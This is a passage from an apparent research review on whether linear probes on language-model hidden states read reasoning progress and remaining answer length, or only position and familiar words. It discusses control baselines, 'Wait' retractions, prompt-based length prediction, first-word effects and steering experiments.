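| 500 | 50% | 12.5% | 31.25% | 18.75 |
| 900 | 90% | 22.5% | 56.25% | 33.75 |
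| 2,000 | finished | 50% | 50% | 0 |

At token 900 the best guess is badly wrong either way, but after token 1,000 position determines p exactly. Because 60% of tokens come after that point, the average error is only 7.5 percentage points, and position explains 77.5% of the variation in p. The best ten-bin probe, for Qwen3-4B, is off by 1.09 bins, or about 11 points.

Real traces have many different lengths, which usually makes position less informative and can make it useless. Suppose that, of the traces still running at any token, half stop before they are twice as long, two thirds stop before they are three times as long, and so on. Then p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 at every token, and position predicts it no better than always guessing 50%. On these traces, an error of 11 points would be strong evidence that the probe reads more than position, but in the example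 with two lengths it would be a poor result. A progress probe's accuracy therefore means little unless we also know how accurately position alone predicts progress on the same traces.

Few studies report the comparisons needed to tell whether a probe reads more than position and familiar words. Eisenstadt and colleagues have no position-only baseline, and the only baselines Merzouk and colleagues use are a constant guess and a countdown. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues compare their probes with position on benchmark problems, where the best probes for the two smaller models led by a few points. They don't report this comparison for the 2,518 questions behind their main results.

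For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the published figures allow a rough estimate of how well position alone can predict remaining length. The answers average about 230 tokens, and always guessing the median total length gives an average error of 58.7 tokens. If total lengths follow a log-normal distribution (with a few very long answers) that matches both figures, the best prediction from position alone would be off by about 54 tokens on average. The assumption seems reasonable because it also implies an error of about 70 tokens for always guessing the same remaining length, close to the actual 70.2.

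Merzouk and colleagues' probe is off by 36.6 tokens, about a third less than an estimate based on position. Some of that difference comes from information in the prompt about the answer's length, and some may come from familiar words.

### What shuffled labels rule out

Merzouk and colleagues trained two control probes on the same answers. Both have the same design, input and amount of training as the real probe, but they learn from the wrong labels. For one, the researchers shuffled the remaining lengths among all tokens in a training batch. For the other, they shuffled them within each answer, so that every answer kept its own labels in a random order. They then scored each probe against the true remaining lengths:

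| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant guess | 70.2 |
| Probe, labels shuffled across the batch | 66.5 |
| Probe, labels shuffled within each answer | 67.6 |
| Probe, true labels | 34.5 |

Shuffling the labels across the batch tests whether a probe with this many weights, or a flaw in the procedure, could produce a low error without any link between hidden states and labels. The control rules this out because its error is only slightly lower than that of the constant guess. It does slightly better because a batch contains only eight answers, so tokens from a long answer still tend to receive larger labels.

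Shuffling the labels within an answer preserves information about its total length but removes their order. A probe trained on these labels can do no better than predict half the total length at every token. Even with the exact total length, its predictions would be off by a quarter of that length on average. The control's error of 67.6 tokens therefore shows that, to do better, a probe must not only distinguish long answers from short ones but also track how far into the answer each token is.

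A predictor that only counted tokens would also beat both controls, because both kinds of shuffling break the link between position and remaining length. By the estimate above, its error would be about 54 tokens. The controls show that the probe has learned something real from the order of the tokens, but they don't show that it has learned anything beyond the token count.

The weak result at the embedding layer of Qwen3-4B shows that the current word alone can't account for the full probe's accuracy. The full probe could still be relying on position, which Qwen3 brings in through attention in later layers, or on phrases. The words "the", "final" and "answer" can each appear anywhere in a solution, but together they suggest that the end is near, and a probe at the embedding layer can't detect the combination.

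### The beginning and end of a trace

The ten-bin probes of Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues are most certain near the beginning and end of DeepScaleR-1.5B's traces, but this needn't reflect an estimate of progress.

Position is enough to explain this at the beginning of a trace. If a trace has between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, token 50 is at most 5% of the way through, so it must be in the first bin. The opening wording is also distinctive. All four unaltered traces that Eisenstadt and colleagues print begin with "Okay, so I", followed by a restatement of the problem.

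Position is less useful near the end, because traces stop at very different token numbers, but familiar wording could still lead to confident predictions there. Eisenstadt and colleagues note that their two models often write the final answer inside a LaTeX box command just before the reasoning trace ends. If DeepScaleR-1.5B does the same, its probe could predict the last bin from the box command alone.

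Some of the certainty at the start and end of a trace is also automatic, because the correct bin there has neighbors on only one side, which leaves the probe fewer nearby bins to spread its probability over than in the middle.

The middle of a trace is therefore a better place to test whether the probe reads an estimate of progress. Stock phrases should be rarer there, and a token's position leaves the most uncertainty about progress. A study could compare the probe's error on tokens between 20% and 80% of the way through with that of a position-only predictor on the same tokens. Neither Eisenstadt and colleagues nor Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues report this comparison.

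### What happens at "Wait"

A probe's estimate of the remaining length can rise during an answer, unlike a countdown. Merzouk and colleagues looked for such rises at the retraction token "Wait" in GSM8K answers. They used Qwen3-4B because stronger models rarely reconsider on these problems. Llama-3.1-8B never wrote "Wait" in 1,313 answers, and Qwen3-32B wrote it three times. Qwen3-4B wrote it 55 times, in 45 of its 1,287 answers.

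For each "Wait", the researchers measured how much the probe's estimate of remaining length changed from the token before. They compared this with the change at 100 tokens from other answers, matched for position and for the probe's average error on the whole answer. The estimate rose by 72.8 tokens on average at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at the matched tokens. It rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the matched tokens. Of the 7,938 distinct tokens in the answers, "Wait" had the largest average rise.

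However, the probe was unreliable on these answers. Of the 55 uses, 53 were in the quarter of answers where its error was highest. In the high-error answer that Merzouk and colleagues print, the estimate rises from 71 to 277 at "Wait", still far below the true value of 802.

Eisenstadt and colleagues found a similar pattern in estimates of the completed fraction. On average, the estimate from their thinking progress vector falls at "wait", "hmm" and "again", and rises at "right" and "so". It also falls when a model starts a problem over. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solves a combinatorics problem with the counting principle, then checks the result with the permutation formula. The estimate drops at token 665, where the second solution begins.

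The hidden states may contain a running estimate of the work left, which the model revises when it finds a mistake or starts to check its answer. Alternatively, the probe may have learned a fixed weight for certain words. Long stretches of text tend to follow "Wait" in the training data, so the probe would give the word a positive weight, and its estimate would rise wherever the word appeared.

The rise in the probe's estimate doesn't show whether it reads more than position and familiar words, because any accurate predictor's estimate should rise too. Suppose a model has just stated a result and has a 90% chance of finishing in 10 tokens and a 10% chance of writing "Wait" and continuing for 300. The expected remaining length is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 300 = 39 tokens. Once the model writes "Wait", it becomes 300. A table of the typical remaining length after each word would also give a higher estimate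 at this point. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because they matched their comparison tokens for position and error but not for the word itself.

Two details count, though not conclusively, against the simplest version of the fixed-weight explanation, in which the probe responds only to the current word. In that case the estimate would fall back at the token after "Wait", but in the printed example it is still 271 six tokens after "Wait". However, attention can carry the information that "Wait" has just occurred into later hidden states. The estimate also began to rise before "Wait", from 7 to 39 to 71, as the model wrote a closing bold mark and a paragraph break, but a paragraph break is itself a sign that more text is coming.

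The other words that Eisenstadt and colleagues list give mixed evidence. The progress estimate also falls at "problem", which probably appears often at the start of a trace, when the model restates the question, and doesn't signal a retraction. That is consistent with a probe that has learned where words usually occur. But the estimate rises at "okay", even though their example traces begin with that word. The drop at token 665 is also ambiguous, because a second solution repeats much of the first one's vocabulary.

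### Separating a revised estimate from a weight on a word

A simple test would compare different uses of "Wait". If the probe is reading a revised estimate of the remaining length, its prediction should rise more when the correction will be long, whereas a fixed weight on the word would add roughly the same amount each time. Merzouk and colleagues already have the data, but 55 uses may be too few, especially since most are in answers where the probe does badly. A harder dataset with more retractions would give a clearer result.

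Researchers could also replace "Wait" with a neutral word and check how much of the rise disappears, or test the probe on sentences where "Wait" doesn't signal a retraction, such as "Wait times average ten minutes". If the estimate rises as much in that sentence, the probe is responding to the word.

The reverse test uses retractions that don't contain the word. Researchers could also leave every answer with "Wait" out of the training data and apply the probe to those answers. A rise at "Wait" would then have to come from what the probe learned from other answers. That could still include similar words, such as "Actually", so researchers would need to exclude answers with those words too.

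The most informative test would measure how much the expected remaining length changes at "Wait". Researchers would stop the model just before the word and sample many continuations, then do the same just after it. The difference in average remaining length is how much an ideal estimate would change. If the probe's rises matched these differences from case to case, a fixed weight on that word could not explain them. The method is practical, since Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues have already sampled eight continuations from each of 3,000 partial traces per model to measure how much chance affects the labels.

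Inspecting the probe's weights directly would be less useful, because a probe can give an entry of the hidden state a large weight just to cancel noise in other entries. A large weight along the direction for "Wait" wouldn't necessarily mean that the probe uses the word as evidence of length. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared the weights of linear classifiers with the direction along which the two classes differ. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

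### Holding position fixed

Position was also a possible confound for Mehrafarin and Konstas. They copied hidden states from a step-by-step solution into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately, then trained probes to predict which transplants would lead to the right answer. Transplants from early in a solution succeed more often, so a probe could predict success just by detecting position.

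As a control, they shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same token position. This preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between the labels and the hidden states. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average score over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the true labels and 0.552 with the shuffled ones, so position explains little of the result.

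They trained another control probe with one random label for each position, which it could learn only by detecting where in the solution a hidden state came from. It scored 0.615, so the hidden states contain some usable information about position, but this information doesn't help much in predicting whether a transplant succeeds.

The same shuffle would work well for progress probes. In the example with traces of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, it would randomly reassign the labels 90% and 22.5% at token 900, so the best prediction would again be 56.25%. After token 1,000, all labels at a given position are identical, so shuffling changes nothing. The control probe's error would show how well a linear probe can predict progress from position alone, and the difference between its error and the real probe's would show how much other information in the hidden states improves the prediction. Few real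 traces reach any particular late position, so researchers would have to shuffle within groups of nearby positions. They would also need a separate position-only predictor, because a linear probe may not make the best use of position.

### Removing position and length

Another approach is to remove the suspected information from the hidden states before fitting the probe. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems with 100% accuracy in Qwen3-14B. They used ridge regression to predict each hidden state from the problem's source dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

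This drop would have occurred even if the model represented the three types of reasoning differently. All the problems of each type came from a single dataset, so removing information about the dataset also removed information about the type. The experiment does show, however, that the original 100% accuracy isn't evidence of such a difference.

An estimate of remaining length falls as the token number rises, so removing everything that correlates with position would also remove part of the estimate. If a probe still worked afterwards, that would be strong evidence that it reads something beyond position, but its failure wouldn't show that the model has no estimate.

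Removing too little is possible as well. Regression on the token number takes out only what changes in proportion to it. If a model encodes position along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with character counts, some of that information would remain. A better method is to subtract the average hidden state at each token number t, and to do the same with the labels. The probe then has to satisfy

w·(h − h̄ₜ) ≈ r − r̄ₜ,

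where h̄ₜ and r̄ₜ are the averages over all traces that reach token t. Position can't help with this task, because it is the same for every trace in the comparison. The probe has to predict which traces will run longer than others that have reached the same point.

Comparisons between easy and hard problems also need to control for trace length. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how directly hidden states move during a solution by dividing the straight-line distance between the first and last states by the length of the path between them. Harder problems had less direct paths because their solutions were longer. After the researchers removed the part of the measure predictable from the logarithm of solution length, harder problems had more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. Similarly, a progress probe could have a higher error on hard problems only because their traces are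 longer.

### Testing for familiar words

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, compared hidden states with both position and wording. They had GPT-5 label passages of reasoning traces as one of eight kinds of step, such as extracting information from the problem, recalling a formula or stating the final answer. They then trained separate classifiers on the position of a passage, on its words and on its hidden states. The scores use the same scale as those of Mehrafarin and Konstas:

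| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

A classifier that uses only words predicts the labels fairly well, but one that uses hidden states does better. The word classifier is a weak baseline because it counts words and ignores their order. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a stronger text-based model could close much of the gap. The same applies to predicting progress. Hidden states depend only on the prompt and the text so far, so a probe can't outperform every possible predictor that uses that text. It can only show that the model has already extracted information that simple word counts miss.

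Jeong and colleagues also tested the hidden-state classifier on passages with vocabulary typical of a different kind of step, and it still scored 0.919 on Qwen3-8B. A progress study could do the same with passages whose wording suggests the wrong stage, such as a mention of the final answer early in a trace or a restatement of the question near the end. If the probe's estimates stayed accurate on these passages, familiar words couldn't be its main source of information.

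They also checked that the classifier still worked among passages from similar relative positions in the trace, where it scored between 0.916 and 0.973. This test doesn't carry over directly to a progress probe, because relative position is the completed fraction that the probe has to predict. Researchers would have to group passages by the number of tokens written so far instead.

These results suggest that the progress signal could also come from the kind of step the model is generating. Different kinds of step tend to occur at different points in a solution, with extraction usually near the beginning and the final answer at the end. If hidden states encode the current kind of step linearly, a probe could estimate the completed fraction reasonably well from a weighted sum that gives extraction a low value and the final answer a high one. Such a probe would use more than position and familiar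 words, but it would not need an estimate of how many steps were left.

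## How much of the final length is settled in advance?

A linear probe can predict part of an answer's length before the model writes its first token. Much of the remaining variation is random. When Llama-3.1-8B answers the same grade-school math question several times, the answers differ from the typical length for that question by about 30 to 35 tokens on average. This is more than half the error of a guess that ignores the question. Predictions from hidden states in the middle of an answer are usually more accurate than the first prediction, but this doesn't show that the model sets a length and follows it.

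### A plan, a revised estimate or a by-product

A model that plans its length computes something about that length early on and uses it in later steps. Merzouk and colleagues cite an example of planning from poetry, in which a model chose a rhyme word before writing the line. They avoid the word "plan" for their own results, which don't show that the model uses the length estimate.

A model could instead estimate the final length and revise that estimate as it generates text. For example, the estimate might rise from 200 tokens to 300 after the model finds a mistake.

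It's also possible that the model has no estimate of length and the probe only reads the current step of the solution, which the model has to represent anyway to predict the next word.

Suppose someone inserts a 50-token digression into an answer that would have ended at 200 tokens. A model with a fixed target length should shorten the rest of the answer to compensate. If the model instead revises its estimate, the expected total should rise to 250. But a probe that detects only the current step in the answer would also imply a total of 250, because the same steps remain. Probe readings alone therefore can't easily distinguish a revised length estimate from a by-product of choosing the next word.

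### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, named two ways hidden states can come to contain information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes features that are irrelevant to the current prediction but useful for later ones. Breadcrumbs are features the model computes for the current prediction that also happen to be useful later.

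Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as position i uses them, the training signal is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for all j ≥ i.

The terms with j = i train a position to predict its own next token, and those with j > i train it to compute information that later positions can use. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the j > i terms. These models can still read earlier hidden states, but training did not optimize those states for later use. The difference in loss between an ordinary and a myopic model measures how much pre-caching helps.

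The first experiment used an artificial task in which it helps to calculate values before they are needed. The model sees a random number at each position and sometimes has to output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if each position has already calculated its own sine. When the task asked for the sum 10% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.016 and the myopic model's was 0.97, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

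On natural text, myopic training raised the loss only slightly. A model with GPT-2's architecture had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could use only the current token. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

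*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds evidence from Gemma 2. The researchers trained linear maps to predict tokens several places ahead from a hidden state, then checked which features the maps used. At every distance tested, pre-cached features contributed less than features that served the immediate prediction. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

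How much a model encodes about later tokens also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also encoded a comparatively large amount about later tokens.

These experiments make breadcrumbs a plausible explanation for the results of length probes, but they cover only short distances. Wu and colleagues trained on sequences of 64 tokens, so training couldn't reinforce computation that helps predict a token 500 positions later. Reinforcement learning, which rewards complete answers, might make reasoning models more likely to store information for much later tokens. But that information could be an intermediate result unrelated to length, like the sines in the artificial task.

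### What the prompt reveals

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear networks on hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict properties of the response, including its length. Predicted and actual lengths correlated strongly for instruction-tuned models and less strongly for base models. The correlation also weakened, but remained positive, when the researchers tested the networks on a different set of prompts.

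They count a model as planning whenever a probe can make non-trivial predictions of this kind. This is a weak criterion, because for many prompts the length of the answer is partly predictable from the prompt alone. A request to list every US president leads to a longer reply than a request to name the first one, and a model can represent the difference between the two requests without planning a length.

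Merzouk and colleagues' linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted the final length better than the best constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On natural-language tasks, its error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times that of the constant guess. To test how well the prompt's wording predicts length, they also fitted ridge regressions to surface features of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. One set of features measured the prompt's length in tokens, characters and words, and the other recorded which words it contained, regardless of order.

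| Predictor of total length | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant guess | 58.7 |
| Prompt length | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Prompt length and words | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 42.3 |

Surface features achieve half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. The other half could come from information about the question that surface features miss, such as how many calculations it needs. *MOSAIC*'s experiments suggested that much of this information needn't be specific to the model that writes the answer.

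Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the length of a reasoning trace can also be predicted before the trace starts. They fitted a lasso regression, a linear method whose penalty sets many weights to zero, to hidden states at the start-thinking marker. On held-out MATH problems, predicted and actual lengths correlated above 0.8 for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For one model the correlation was 0.84, which corresponds to about 71% of the variance in trace length.

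The hidden states also shift in a consistent direction as problems get harder. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average state for the easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels from the average for each of the other four. The four vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.99, and their size grew roughly in proportion to the extra tokens that the harder problems needed. They interpret the shared direction as a signal that allocates reasoning length in advance.

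The direction could equally well encode difficulty, since it was found by comparing easy problems with hard ones. A model that represents a problem as hard will tend to write more steps, whether or not it has allocated tokens to them. Researchers could separate the two interpretations by testing whether the probe still predicts length among problems of the same difficulty.

In another test, the researchers altered questions with an attack designed to make models overthink, and the probe predicted longer traces for the altered questions. This suggests that the probe responds to more than the difficulty of mathematics problems. But the attack also changes the prompt, so the probe could be responding to unusual text. Sheng and colleagues also steered the models with the difficulty vector, which tests whether the vector can influence length rather than how much of the length the prompt determines.

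### The limit set by random sampling

Merzouk and colleagues measured how much random sampling changes answer length by having Llama-3.1-8B answer each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions ten times. On average, an answer's length differed by 34.8 tokens from the median of the other nine answers to the same question. This figure is slightly too high because the median of nine answers is an estimate of the true median. Using the median of all ten gave 30.0 tokens, which is slightly too low because that median includes the answer being compared with it.

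The true spread lies between these values, and no predictor that uses only the prompt can have an average error below it. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens is 1.22 to 1.41 times the spread. If the true spread is the higher value, the probe achieves 69% of the possible improvement over a constant guess, and the surface features achieve 34%.

Even a predictor that used all the information in the question would lower the average error only from 58.7 tokens to between 30 and 35. The proportional reduction in variance would be larger, roughly two thirds to three quarters, if lengths have a similarly shaped distribution within a question and across the whole dataset. The remaining variance depends on which tokens are sampled. These estimates are for one model on one dataset at a temperature of 0.7, and they could differ elsewhere.

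With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the spread would be zero. Dong and colleagues used this method, so in their experiments the prompt fixed the whole response, including its length. A fixed length doesn't imply a plan, though. Someone who works out 1 ÷ 97 by long division will write 96 digits before they repeat, but doesn't need to know that number at the start.

### Comparing the probe with a countdown

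The countdown baseline counts down from the estimate made at the end of the prompt, without revising it. The table shows the countdown's average error minus the per-token probe's, in tokens, so negative values mean that the countdown did better.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | −4.6 | −1.8 | 68.3 |
| Countdown | 0.4 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
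| MATH | 13.5 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.3 | −6.4 | 2.5 |
| OpenThoughts | −2.4 | −4.2 | 24.5 |
| TriviaQA | 10.9 | 24.1 | not run |

The probe does better by more than one token in 13 of the 20 pairs and worse in five, and the difference is within one token in the other two. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that the estimate usually changes during generation.

Some improvement is expected, because the text reveals how the random choices have turned out. Suppose the first estimate is 200 tokens but the answer runs to 400. The countdown from that estimate is 200 tokens too low until token 200, then stays at zero while the model writes another 200. A probe can do better just by detecting that the solution isn't finished. Its estimate can also go up, as it does at "Wait". The probe's advantage over the countdown is therefore good evidence that later hidden states contain new information about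 the ending, but that information could come from breadcrumbs as easily as from a revised estimate of length.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the countdown, because its starting estimate comes from a probe trained on one hidden state per text, while the per-token probe trains on every token. This matters most on small datasets. On Count, which has only 301 training texts, Mistral's first estimate is off by 135 tokens on average, which makes the countdown easy to beat.

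In another respect, the countdown has an advantage. It receives the exact elapsed position t, which the per-token probe has to extract from the hidden state. A loss for the probe therefore doesn't show that the hidden state contains nothing new. A better test would give one linear predictor both sources:

r̂ = a(T̂₀ − t) + w·h + b,

where T̂₀ is the first estimate of total length, h is the current hidden state, and a, w and b are fitted. If including h lowers the error on new texts, the hidden state adds information to the countdown.

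On OpenThoughts, the closest of these datasets to long reasoning, the countdown does slightly better than the per-token probe for Llama and Olmo, but much worse for Mistral. Taken at face value, the Llama and Olmo results mean that the middle of an answer adds nothing to what a probe can read at the start. The Olmo result isn't stable, however, because the per-token probe's error in the runs for the transfer tests was about 14 tokens lower than the countdown's error in the main runs.

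The 1,024-token limit also removed many of the most relevant answers, because answers that run far beyond their first estimate are more likely to reach the limit. The results are therefore only weak evidence against revision in long reasoning, and they provide no evidence for it. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained ten-bin probes on much longer traces, but they did not compare them with a countdown from a prompt-based estimate.

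Dong and colleagues tracked prediction accuracy through generation, but not for length. They predicted which animal would appear in a story and whether the answer to a multiple-choice question would be correct. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overall plan, then focuses on local choices, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear.

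The dip may have a simpler cause. The researchers trained their probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, then applied them to states from later in the response. States in the middle of a response could contain the same information in a different form, which these probes would miss. Training new probes at each point would show whether the information weakens. The same experiment on length would be more relevant here.

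### One partial trace, several correct answers

Once part of a trace exists, its final length is less uncertain, but still not fixed. Suppose a model has written 2,000 tokens, and three possible continuations add 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500 tokens. The completed fraction at token 2,000 is then 57%, 50% or 44%, depending on which continuation the model writes. A probe that predicts the average, 50.5%, will be off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

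Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this spread on 500 MATH-500 traces from each of their three models. They cut each trace at six points and sampled eight continuations from each cut, at a temperature of 0.6. For every cut, they calculated how far the eight values of the completed fraction lay from their average:

| Model | Average deviation, percentage points | Deviation relative to the average fraction |
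|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.5 | 16.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5.9 | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The relative deviation is more informative about total length. If a model has written 100 tokens, totals of 3,000 and 6,000 give completed fractions of 3.3% and 1.7%, which differ by less than two percentage points even though one trace is twice as long as the other. Since all eight continuations begin after the same number of tokens, the relative deviation of the fraction is roughly that of the total length. For a 4,000-token trace, this would be a deviation of about 670 tokens for Qwen3-0.6B, 580 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 260 for Qwen3-4B.

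The relative deviation generally falls as the trace goes on, so more of the length becomes settled. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more stable lengths, but the three models differ in training as well as size. A length limit could also make a model's lengths look more stable, because continuations cut off at the same point all have the same length.

Chance explains only part of the readouts' errors. On mathematics benchmarks, the errors of the best probes for DeepScaleR-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B were roughly three times the spread in the table. The comparison is approximate because the probe tests included two further benchmarks and used traces from fine-tuned models. Still, it seems possible in principle to predict where a partly written trace will end much more accurately than these probes do.

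When a model reliably stops near the same point, an ideal predictor could estimate the final length by sampling many continuations and averaging their lengths. The current hidden state doesn't have to contain that estimate, since the model may stop there only because each step leads to a similar next step.

### How the first word changes the length

The first word of a reasoning trace can have a large effect on its length. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which usually begin with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". On GSM8K, traces that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer on average. The difference remains when researchers force the model to start with a given word, so differences between the questions don't fully explain it.

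The opening could affect length just by leading to different early text. To test this, Liu and colleagues took traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright", kept the first 200 tokens, and replaced only the first one. The model then continued from the edited text. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens still to come:

| Model | GSM8K, original word | GSM8K, "First" | MATH-500, original word | MATH-500, "First" |
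|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 525 | 3,343 | 2,234 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 347 | 2,796 | 1,859 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 666 | 3,101 | 2,339 |

Changing one word out of 200 shortened the rest of the response by 51% to 66% on GSM8K, 25% to 34% on MATH-500, and 5% to 13% on programming problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by about three percentage points at most, so the edit didn't simply break the models' reasoning.

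The reverse edit lengthened the traces. When "Okay" replaced "To" or "First" on GSM8K, the average remainder rose from 48 to 510 tokens for the smallest model, but only from 43 to 75 for Distill-Qwen-7B. A few very long continuations could produce the average of 510 without a typical trace becoming ten times longer. If 6% of continuations ran for 8,000 tokens, they alone would add 480 to the average.

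The first word has most of its influence at a few later positions. Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities at each position under two different opening words, with all the other text unchanged. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for about 69% to 82% of the total difference. These positions also tended to attend more to the first word.

The researchers then blocked the sensitive positions from attending to the first word. This reduced the difference in length between traces beginning with "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%, although it affected less than a quarter of positions. Blocking every third position instead reduced the difference less. Attention to the first word therefore helps maintain its effect on length long after the opening.

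In another experiment, the researchers kept the original first word but, at the sensitive positions, used the probabilities the model produces when the trace starts with the other word. Traces that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long with the probabilities from "Okay" traces, and the reverse swap shortened traces by 53% to 90%. Swapping at the sensitive positions also had more effect than swapping at every third position, but that is almost guaranteed, because the sensitive positions were chosen as the ones where the two sets of probabilities differed most.

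These results limit how much of the final length a model can determine by the end of the prompt. The model generates the first word after the hidden state that Sheng and colleagues probed. If "Okay" and "First" are equally likely openings for a question, that state can at best predict the average of two very different lengths. The high correlations on MATH are still possible if one kind of opening is much more likely than the other for most questions, or if differences between questions are much larger than the effect of the first word.

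It's less clear whether the first word starts a plan. It could put the model into a brief or thorough style that later steps keep accessing through attention, without setting a number of tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn during training to associate certain expressions with longer or shorter reasoning. That would resemble breadcrumbs, since "First" is a natural way to begin a solution and its effect on length could be incidental.

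The same edit would be a good test for a length probe. Researchers could replace "Okay" with "First" in a 200-token prefix and read the probe at the last token before the model continues. The position and the other 199 tokens would be identical, so a probe that relies on position and recent words should hardly change its estimate. If the estimate fell by about as much as the actual remaining length did, the hidden state would have to contain information about how the model will continue.

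## Does the model use the signal to decide when to stop?

Researchers have not yet shown that a language model uses the readable progress signal to decide when to stop. Two studies changed the length of a model's output by adding a probe's weights to the model's hidden states. In the study of reasoning traces, this may only make some words more likely and others less likely throughout the text. The result in the study of ordinary answers is harder to explain that way, but that study did not compare the probe's weights with random directions. Neither study removed the model's own progress signal.

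### What would show use

If the hidden states contain an estimate of the remaining length, and later layers raise the stop token's probability as that estimate approaches zero, then erasing the estimate should disrupt stopping. The model might keep writing after it has finished an answer, or stop in the middle of one. If the estimate is only a by-product, erasing it would prevent the probe from predicting remaining length but wouldn't change where the model stops.

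*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models settle on a language to write in, gives a formula for erasing a direction:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d,

where d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average hidden state. This sets the component along d to its average value at every token and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. A progress probe that reads only this direction would then show about 50% from the first token to the last.

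Replacing the signal is a more specific test. Researchers would take the component along d from a text with 500 tokens left and put it into a hidden state with 100 left:

h′ = h + ((h_other − h)·d) d.

If the model uses its estimate of the remaining length to decide when to stop, replacing that estimate with a larger one should make it less likely to stop, and replacing it with a smaller one should make it more likely. Gurnee and colleagues met this standard in their line-break experiments, where they both deleted and replaced the character count.

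Both tests need a comparison with random directions, because almost any edit to the hidden states changes the text. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction changed the wording of most completions but hardly affected how often the behaviour under study occurred.

Steering can show that shifting hidden states along a direction changes the output's length, but not that the model uses that direction to decide when to stop. Many shifts could change the length, including one that makes the model's style terser or one that discourages it from checking its work. The model might never use the direction to control length in ordinary generation.

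### Steering with the thinking progress vector

Eisenstadt and colleagues added a multiple of their thinking progress vector θ to the last-layer hidden state at each step:

h_α = h + αθ.

The progress readout from the altered state is θ·h + α‖θ‖², so a positive α raises it by the same amount for every h. If θ had length 0.05, α = 100 would add 25 percentage points. They call raising the readout this way "overclocking" and expected it to shorten the reasoning.

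They fitted θ on 80 MATH-500 problems and tested the steering on the other 420. An answer counts only if the model writes it inside a LaTeX box before the token limit. They also tried a prompt that asks for concise work. The table shows how many of the boxed answers were correct:

| Model | Prompt | Token limit | No steering | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | Standard | 512 | 36 of 38 | 100 of 106 |
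| Qwen-32B | Standard | 2,048 | 278 of 280 | 284 of 296 |
| Qwen-32B | Concise | 512 | 53 of 59 | 148 of 160 |
| Qwen-32B | Concise | 2,048 | 316 of 321 | 300 of 337 |
| Llama-8B | Standard | 512 | 6 of 6 | 26 of 30 |
| Llama-8B | Standard | 2,048 | 112 of 122 | 102 of 113 |
| Llama-8B | Concise | 512 | 50 of 55 | 91 of 118 |
| Llama-8B | Concise | 2,048 | 153 of 172 | 142 of 192 |

The largest gains come with a 512-token limit, which most unsteered traces hit before they reach an answer. For Qwen-32B with the standard prompt, steering nearly triples the number of correct answers, while the share of boxed answers that are correct hardly changes (95% and 94%). Steering helps here because the model reaches its answer sooner.

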